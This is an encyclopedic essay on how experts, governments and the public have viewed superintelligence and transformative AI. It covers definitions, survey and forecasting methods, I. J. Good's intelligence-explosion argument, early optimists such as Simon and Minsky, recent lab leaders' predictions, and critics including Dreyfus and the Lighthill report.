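# How experts, governments and the public have regarded superintelligence and transformative AI

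## What superintelligence and transformative AI mean, and where opinions about them are recorded

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it outdoes people at everything. Mathematicians, engineers, philosophers, officials and newspaper readers have held opinions about such machines since the 1940s, mostly using other names for them. They have disagreed about whether the machines are possible, how soon they might be built, and whether anyone should prepare for them.

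The field of AI dates from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College took up a conjecture, made the year before, that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, puts the peak of enthusiasm between 1956 and 1973. Then American military funding fell, and a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to stop supporting AI research at all but two universities. The first "AI winter" followed, a period of reduced funding and confidence after unmet expectations. Historians disagree about the dates, and Nils Nilsson counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years. Investment recovered in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to a narrow commercial job such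 as configuring computer orders, and fell again at the end of the decade. From about 2012, deep learning, in which layered neural networks learn from large amounts of data, took over most of the field. In November 2022 OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months.

Four years later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, using the company's model Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported the announcement that day, before anyone outside the company had checked the proof. Alpöge had released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and on November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics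 library, certified it as correct. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it, on a test that puts a program in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal for itself.

### The terms

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. A superintelligence may run on a digital computer or on cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, however much they achieve, because they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation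 with "the scientific community". The statistician I. J. Good had described the same idea in 1965 under the name "ultraintelligent machine".

The term transformative AI comes from grantmaking. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) wanted a looser category for Open Philanthropy that defined AI by the size of its consequences. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition includes any of the following: systems that can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition; systems that can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages; or an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

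*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what an advance must do to be "comparable to the industrial revolution". Newcomers tend to underestimate how large the change must be. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the original industrial revolution than they did with the Black Death or the world wars.

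A system could be transformative without being superintelligent. Suppose, following one of Karnofsky's examples, that a program reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Suppose also that it cannot negotiate a contract, comfort a patient or tell when someone is lying. It would change almost everyone's life, but its lack of social skills would be enough to keep it from meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

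Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of "most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organization RAND, collect eight definitions, including one that measures AGI as a percentage (27 for GPT-4, 57 for GPT-5). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has shifted. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither offered a definition or a test, so someone could accept every published result for GPT-6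 Astra and still disagree with both.

Survey researchers needed a firmer definition. For a questionnaire they sent in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided the terms "AGI" and "singularity", which would have tied them to particular camps. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert reported being unable to say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions most people work in.

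The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which questioned published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, also uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but defines it differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first round, defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than the earlier definition, which required machines to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The survey instead asks some respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and both exclude work, such as jury service, that is meant to be done by humans.

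Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet Grace, Stewart and colleagues, who ran the 2023 round, report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but of FAOL only by 2116. They do not know why, but suggest that some respondents may have considered adoption when answering the FAOL question, despite being told not to. Specialists make the same mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment, and at one point they attach the 2012 wording of HLMI to the 2023 figures. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires checking the original questionnaires first.

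The RAND study usefully separates three moments that a "date for AGI" might refer to: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes productivity, labor markets or security. After American factories adopted electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. Software spreads faster, so the lag may be far shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor before 2045 could both be right.

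### Four questions

Arguments about superintelligence often mix up four questions: whether such a machine is possible, when it will come if it is, whether it would be good or bad for people, and what, if anything, anyone should do about it now.

The better questionnaires ask separately whether advanced AI will arrive, when, and how good or bad it would be. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a "never" box beside the choice of years, then asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist and to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five outcomes, from extremely good to existential catastrophe. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) also asks how much society should prioritize AI safety research and what speed of progress would leave respondents most hopeful. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), begun in 2025, covered dangers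 and benefits in separate rounds, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

A view about when advanced AI will arrive does not settle whether to work on its risks now. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades away or more, but held that making them safe looked hard enough to justify starting at once. Karnofsky thought the only defensible position on timing was "very high uncertainty", and put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Although that estimate allowed that it probably would not arrive by 2036, Open Philanthropy made the risks a major priority. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, whom Karnofsky quotes, also supposed that dangerous AI might be centuries off, but saw no productive way to work on it.

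People have also expected such machines soon without expressing alarm. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints. Minsky was 33 and described himself as very optimistic, though his optimism was about whether the research would succeed, not whether its success would be good for anyone.

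People can consider a problem serious without wanting to work on it first. Grace and colleagues showed researchers an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for rather than what they wanted. More than half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but in general the researchers did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

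### Where the opinions are recorded

Only surveys can show how opinion divides within a group, and they are scarce for most of the period. Muehlhauser found one from 1972, covering 67 British and American computer scientists, and no other on human-level AI until 2005. Their results also depend heavily on who replies. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of those invited from conferences on AGI answered, compared with 10% of the members of a Greek professional association. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the field's best-known critic, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed a sample of other non-respondents and got three more replies, too few to show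 whether the majority who had not replied thought differently.

Karnofsky suspects that those who do reply to surveys mostly answer off the cuff, without breaking the problem into parts. Müller and Bostrom wanted to "gauge the perception" and did not offer their results as well-founded predictions. A survey can be good evidence of what researchers believed in a given year even if it is poor evidence of what will happen.

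Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly. LEAP surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a question on AI's impact that they had answered nine months before. The shift in their averages therefore reflects changed minds rather than a changed sample, which two separate surveys could not establish. Wording can still cause problems for panels. Some LEAP questions ask people to predict what the panel will later conclude, and the institute corrected its first report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found that it had misdescribed one of these questions. Forecasts on public platforms such as Metaculus change within days of news, but the questions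 need an event that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues note that this tends to narrow "AGI" to something easier to achieve, which forecasters therefore expect sooner.

Press archives show what reached ordinary readers and when, but they are a much weaker record of what researchers thought. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence within eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and later called the quotation "made up". The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and referred to Alan Turing as Ronald, so Muehlhauser had reason to distrust it, although Minsky's own memory of what he had expected in 1970 is also hard to check. Headlines also seldom include how many experts hold a view and how many don't. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote in November that experts say superintelligent AI may come as soon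 as next year. Some experts do say this, but readers can't learn from a headline how many others do not.

Conference papers, journal articles and books give the reasoning in the author's own words, and until about 2014 most discussion of long-term AI risk took place in them. They can't show how many people hold a view, because people who think a subject isn't worth discussing rarely write papers about it. Later writers also quote them out of context. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and people have cited the line ever since as proof of early folly. The same passage then lists work in which people would keep a comparative advantage, from operating earth-moving equipment to serving customers face to face.

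Official reports record what a government or its advisers were willing to endorse, and are sometimes followed by a decision that historians can date. Lighthill's report is one example. In another, an American advisory committee found in 1966 that there was no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text, and the government then cancelled its funding for such projects. Historians usually can't tell what the officials privately believed, and a report may omit superintelligence because of disbelief, lack of interest or its terms of reference.

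### Reading a forecast

Most of the numbers in these records are medians or probabilities. A median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. Müller and Bostrom report 2040 as the median year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance, while the average was 2081. The average is later because respondents could choose years from 2012 to 5000, and a few very distant dates raise an average without moving the median. The calculation left out the seven people who ticked "never" for that question, which makes the published median slightly earlier than it would otherwise be.

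ESPAI's 2047 is a different kind of figure: the year when an average of the respondents' forecast curves reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent (a 10% chance by one year, 50% by another, and so on), fitted a curve to each set, and averaged the curves. The median respondent did not necessarily give 2047 as the year for a 50% chance.

A single outcome rarely proves a probability forecast right or wrong. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been sound. To test such forecasts, we can check whether it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance. There is no comparable series of outcomes for testing forecasts about superintelligence.

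Probabilities also come with conditions that are easy to overlook. The median LEAP expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute set a high standard for AGI, requiring a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. If the panel ever reaches that agreement, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. A single forecaster with exactly these views would put the chance by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would not reach even odds until the later 2050s, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a misleading summary.

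## The view that machines will soon surpass us and that this is welcome

Several founders of AI expected machines to surpass the human mind within their lifetimes, and looked forward to it. They thought a machine cleverer than any scientist would solve problems that had defeated scientists, and they took their first programs as evidence that they knew how to build one. The heads of some leading AI companies now hold a similar view. Much of this view goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and later wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine".

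### Good's argument

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mainly about whether networks of artificial neurons could learn to recognize shapes. Near the end, Good considers what would happen if such research succeeded. Once engineers had built a machine good enough to design machines, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could have it design a better one. The new machine would also be a better designer, so its successor would be better still, and an "explosion" would occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work.

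*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would do it better than any engineer. It would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

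Good also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of average intelligence would be a poor investment, but thought that anyone able to build one could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the price. One estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100 billion or more. Good suggested a value a million times greater for an ultraintelligent machine, a "megakeynes", but said it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

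The weak point in Good's 1965 argument is his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur. A machine can be a better designer than its makers and still improve slowly, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose the first redesign takes two years. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series fits into four years, but if each takes twice as long, the sixth alone takes 64. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern. His definition also compares the machine with individual people, whereas whole industries design computers. A defender can reply that the owners could run many copies, and that electronics is far faster than nerve cells (Good expected a millionfold advantage in pulse speed).

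Good welcomed the machine because he thought people needed it. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and he expected it to help with problems "created by microbes and men". In 1959, though, he wrote that the intelligence explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He also suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He valued simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen that transition and give people time to adapt. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

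Good's estimates changed over the years. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or roughly 1972 to 1989. Muehlhauser found a more exact guess from 1962, in which Good put the date at 1978 and the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Good reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but only a million of those years were in human form, so the hard part was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby, and then to a baby Newton, would take comparatively little more work. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century, and by 1970 his estimate was about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

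Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn through reward and punishment and easily handle ordinary language. Companies build AI in a similar way today, although Good also thought tiny radio transmitters might connect the neurons.

### Simon, Newell and Minsky

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell already had working programs when Simon delivered their joint address at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on November 14, 1957. They published the address as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Operations research, the use of mathematics in management, could solve problems that someone had already put into numbers, but an executive drafting a sick-leave policy faces a problem that isn't in that form. Simon and Newell said that computers could now begin to solve such problems too, using heuristics, which are rules of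 thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer.

Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints the evidence that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell offered. Their program, written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another program had learned to tell two printed characters apart. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, and one at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few", but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem that it had discovered, and write music that critics admired. He also expected that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements about them. He gave no date for his larger claim that the range of problems machines could handle would match the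 range of the human mind "in a visible future".

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print to Simon and Newell's predictions. In *Letter to the Editor* (1958), they summarized his charges, that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and replied to each.

Simon's line about machines doing "any work that a man can do" comes from a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes enough of the essay to show how the claim fits with Simon's belief that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. Simon expected that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization, but how firms would use them was a separate question. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers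 at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, firms would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

Muehlhauser takes the passage on comparative advantage as a reason to doubt that Simon had fully general machines in mind. This is a weak reason, because the principle holds even when machines are better at everything. A stronger reason is that, elsewhere in the essay, Simon thought engineers would duplicate the brain's problem-solving within about a decade but were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", which is hard to reconcile with machines performing every function in an organization. Either way, he expected that people would still have work to do.

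In his 1961 remark about machines surpassing people "within our lifetime", Marvin Minsky added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. By 1967 he was more definite. He wrote that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

The histories that Muehlhauser read suggest two reasons for this confidence. Many of the young researchers believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that they could isolate them in chess as well as anywhere else. They also supposed that finding out how people think would take a matter of years. Outsiders did not always go along with them. At a 1961 panel Minsky suggested that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, might with more memory be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, though he said he doubted it.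 He also offered to bet that it could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs called these "nice bets" and asked how long he would have to wait. (Hubert Dreyfus made the fuller case against them.)

### The Life article

*Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, attributed to Minsky the most famous prediction of the period, though he may never have made it. The prediction was that within three to eight years a machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then teach itself to the level of genius within months. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years", but that all of them agreed that such a machine would come and that it might wipe out war and poverty. He also mentioned doubters, mostly hardware engineers,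 who considered talk of computer autonomy a lot of hoopla.

Minsky's denial included a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser was still hoping to find in 2016. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, said that Darrach had invented other quotations too, and had described things he never saw. The article describes the robot rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour and stopping to look into each room, but Raphael recalled that the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and demonstrated nothing. These objections make it hard to rely on anything else in the article, including the colleagues' estimate of fifteen years.

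Minsky later said that in those days he had believed in "realism", as expressed in his colleague John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest version of the remark Muehlhauser could find dates from 1977, after the first funding cuts, when McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, however, McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Minsky's 1967 passage is undisputed, so the dispute over *Life* affects how many years he had in mind but has little bearing on whether he was an optimist.

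### Extrapolating computing power

After the early 1970s, few researchers gave dates. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three made from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. For all three, they estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in computer power until it reached that level.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because engineers had tried to program some of what the retina does. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to match the retina, and some 10,000 times as many, or ten trillion, to match the whole brain. He predicted that a $10 million computer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 one by 2030. The computing power a dollar buys would have to double about every eighteen months for the price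 to fall that far in twenty years.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs ten quadrillion calculations a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. He still expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029, and a "singularity", in which machine intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity, in 2045. At Moravec's rate of growth, even a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed shifts the date by only fifteen years.

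Anyone can check a forecast based on hardware trends against the price of computers, but no one could check Simon's or Minsky's sense of how the research was going. However, a computer as fast as a brain does nothing intelligent until someone works out what it should run, and hardware trends don't show when that will happen. Moravec and Kurzweil assumed that software would follow once researchers had cheap hardware to experiment on. The success of deep learning, which needs enormous amounts of computation, has made that assumption look better than it did in 1988.

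Their hopes went well beyond Good's. Both expected people to merge with their machines, give up biological bodies and spread intelligence through the universe.

### The laboratory leaders

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the television program *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to *The Free Press Journal* in *'It's Soon'*. His predicted date had thus moved earlier, whereas Good's moved later as the years passed. Hassabis sets a high standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. In November 2026 Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would exist before 2028, the news site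 Digg reported.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the benefits he hoped AI would bring. He wrote that AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer, and that it could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. Most diseases would become treatable, and people might live twice as long. Amodei did not expect everything to happen at once, because growing cells and running clinical trials take time, a limit Good had overlooked when he described machines taking over science.

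Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that AI already helps researchers build better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". People still direct the work, so it is not yet the intelligence explosion that Good described. But Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, is a clear case of a machine taking on one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Simon and Newell had expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by 1967.

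### Whether the optimists have an interest in optimism

Company leaders use these expectations to raise money, as researchers did before them. In 1959 Good reviewed the work of Frank Rosenblatt, who designed the perceptron, an early neural network. The first contribution Good listed was a well-chosen name, along with publicity that had helped bring in a $100,000 grant. Patrick Winston, a senior AI researcher, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when funding was scarce the field had found itself "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

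That motive does not fit everyone, though. Good was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service in 1959 and had no machine to sell. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes on the project. In 1984, when expert systems were attracting heavy investment, Minsky complained that they relied largely on programming techniques twenty years old. Senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" that year to warn their colleagues against promising too much, even though their own funding depended on the enthusiasm they were trying to temper. Legg already gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 in 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, so the billions that followed cannot explain his date.

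Selection bias is a harder objection to answer. People who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field, start companies and publish dates. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable, and thinks doubters may have had less reason to publish one. Of the 65 individual forecasts he examined, 18 came from one close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s. Conversable Economist attributes overoptimism more to excitement than to money, and suggests that the most imaginative experts may be so taken with the advances that they understate the difficulties. Such people can be sincere and still give a misleading impression of what their colleagues believe.

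Anyone can check Good's argument and Moravec's curves, regardless of who would gain if they were right. When the head of a laboratory predicts that machines will surpass us within two or three years, the forecast is based partly on unreleased systems and unpublished results. Outsiders cannot examine these, so they have to decide how far to trust the person making the forecast.

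## The view that known methods cannot get there

Unlike the heads of today's AI companies, the technical skeptics have mostly based their arguments on publicly described programs. Few thought machine intelligence was impossible. They thought the methods of their day worked on simple problems for reasons that did not apply to hard ones, so those successes were no reason to expect general intelligence.

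### Dreyfus and the first step

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, compared the predictions of Simon and others with what their programs had done since. He repeatedly found early success followed by a stall. In October 1960, Simon and Newell's chess program lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but no machine was doing so by then. American agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mainly learned that grammar and meaning were more complicated than anyone had suspected.

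The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that describes the error as mistaking a program that handles a simple case for the beginnings of a practical intelligent machine. Others later called it the "first-step fallacy".

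The comparison with tree climbing proves nothing by itself, because progress can also slow down on a path that does reach its goal. Dreyfus acknowledged this, so he needed a reason to think that the hard problems were different in kind. He found one in a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that a rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then worked through the possible moves and replies, which he called "counting out". People consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so the player could hardly have found the rook by checking everything on the board. Chess programs could only count out. Dreyfus thought they also lacked the related abilities to tell the essential features of a problem from the incidental ones and to use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means.

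He then sorted tasks by how much they depended on these abilities. He thought computers could do rote work, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and formal work simple enough to solve by calculation, such as checkers. They could make only a little progress on chess, go and proofs in branches of mathematics that have no mechanical procedure for deciding what is true. Ordinary language and everyday situations were beyond digital computers. Dreyfus recommended that people and computers work together. In chess, for example, a player could pick out the interesting area of the board and a machine could count out the moves.

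Muehlhauser found that few AI researchers responded to Dreyfus, and that those who did often misrepresented his work. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden his program's difficulties. Muehlhauser judged the 1965 paper's criticisms of the methods of the time largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also called Dreyfus sloppy for often writing that a task was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s.

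### Taube and Shannon

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, had published a more sweeping argument in 1961, that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out machine intelligence. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. Muehlhauser points out that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, and that Taube never explained why a machine could not be too. People can't prove every truth either, so a machine would not need to do so to match them. Taube also held that translation takes intuition, which is close to what Dreyfus would argue, but he again relied on Gödel's theorem to claim that computers could not have it.

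If Taube had been right, no future invention could have helped. By contrast, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said at a panel discussion in 1961 that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain exactly, provided that someone could describe the brain in full detail, which nobody could. Existing computers did one small operation at a time, and a single wrong connection could make them fail, whereas a brain has many neurons active at once and keeps working when some of them fail. Shannon suggested that recognizing patterns or translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had a job that anyone could easily describe.

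Dreyfus quoted Shannon to support his case, although Shannon was more hopeful than he was. A colleague who had ranked scientists by how close they thought computers were to thinking placed Shannon slightly on the optimistic side. In 1963 Shannon expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated networks of neurons, which then had a few thousand units at most. Neural networks eventually proved the more successful approach, but they came to dominate the field long after those twenty years had passed.

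### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the same kind of criticism reached the people funding the research. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI projects, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. Lighthill finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year with comments from four other scientists, and the publication became known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

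Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, which aimed to replace people at specific tasks, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system, though both had achieved less than their practitioners had hoped. The third part was building robots, in which he included programs that played games, solved puzzles or moved imaginary blocks around a table. Researchers defended this work as a bridge between the other two. Lighthill thought it had failed to connect them, and that a general-purpose problem solver seemed "as remote as ever".

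Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. A program with thirty options at every step faces about 590 trillion sequences when it looks ten steps ahead, and a computer thirty times as fast can look only one step further. Programs avoided the explosion when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, as they did for a successful program that worked out the structure of molecules. Lighthill thought the intelligence in such cases came from those people. The best chess programs played at the level of an English county club player, well above what Dreyfus had seen in 1965, but they depended on formulas that people had devised for judging a position. Lighthill called machine reading of handwriting "completely out of reach" and the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech "wholly wasted".

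Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist whose comments the council printed alongside the survey, replied that the middle category was basic research into the general principles behind intelligent behavior, and he doubted that the other two could flourish without it. John McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many authors but cited no specific papers. In the 1980s, Donald Michie, who had led much of the Edinburgh work, was still calling Lighthill hasty and unqualified. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from the archives that Lighthill had spent 39 full days on the survey, and that his three-part scheme closely resembled one Michie had drawn up in 1964.

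Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but an overview that accompanies the online edition of his report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council, which lasted almost a decade. During that time the government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. The next major program began only after a review meeting in September 1982, when Japan had already announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The report probably did not cause all the damage. Agar shows that the council steered Lighthill toward his conclusions beforehand, and according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was already worried about what the Edinburgh plans would cost. Lighthill also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and he would have been hard to persuade that robots stacking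 blocks met that standard. In 1982 he still maintained that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh.

### The warning of 1984

By 1984 funding for AI had returned, and this time the warning came from inside the field. Drew McDermott opened a panel of senior AI scientists by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had worked in AI for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. To prevent an "AI winter", he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

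Expert systems did work, and one that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The older researchers worried because buyers were repeating the first-step fallacy by treating these programs as the start of something more general. Minsky and his colleague Roger Schank told *Fortune* that cheaper computers had merely made old techniques practical, and that real advances would need new ideas. The programs could not learn, so people had to write every rule for each new subject by hand. Investment collapsed at the end of the decade, as McDermott and his colleagues had foreseen. They wanted to protect research on machine intelligence, whereas Lighthill had been willing to see the field break up.

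### What later methods overcame

The skeptics were mostly right about the programs of their time. Simon's ten-year predictions failed, and hand-written rules never produced a general intelligence. Lighthill correctly reported that general systems able to learn from a large store of knowledge were unlikely before the end of the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about what might come later.

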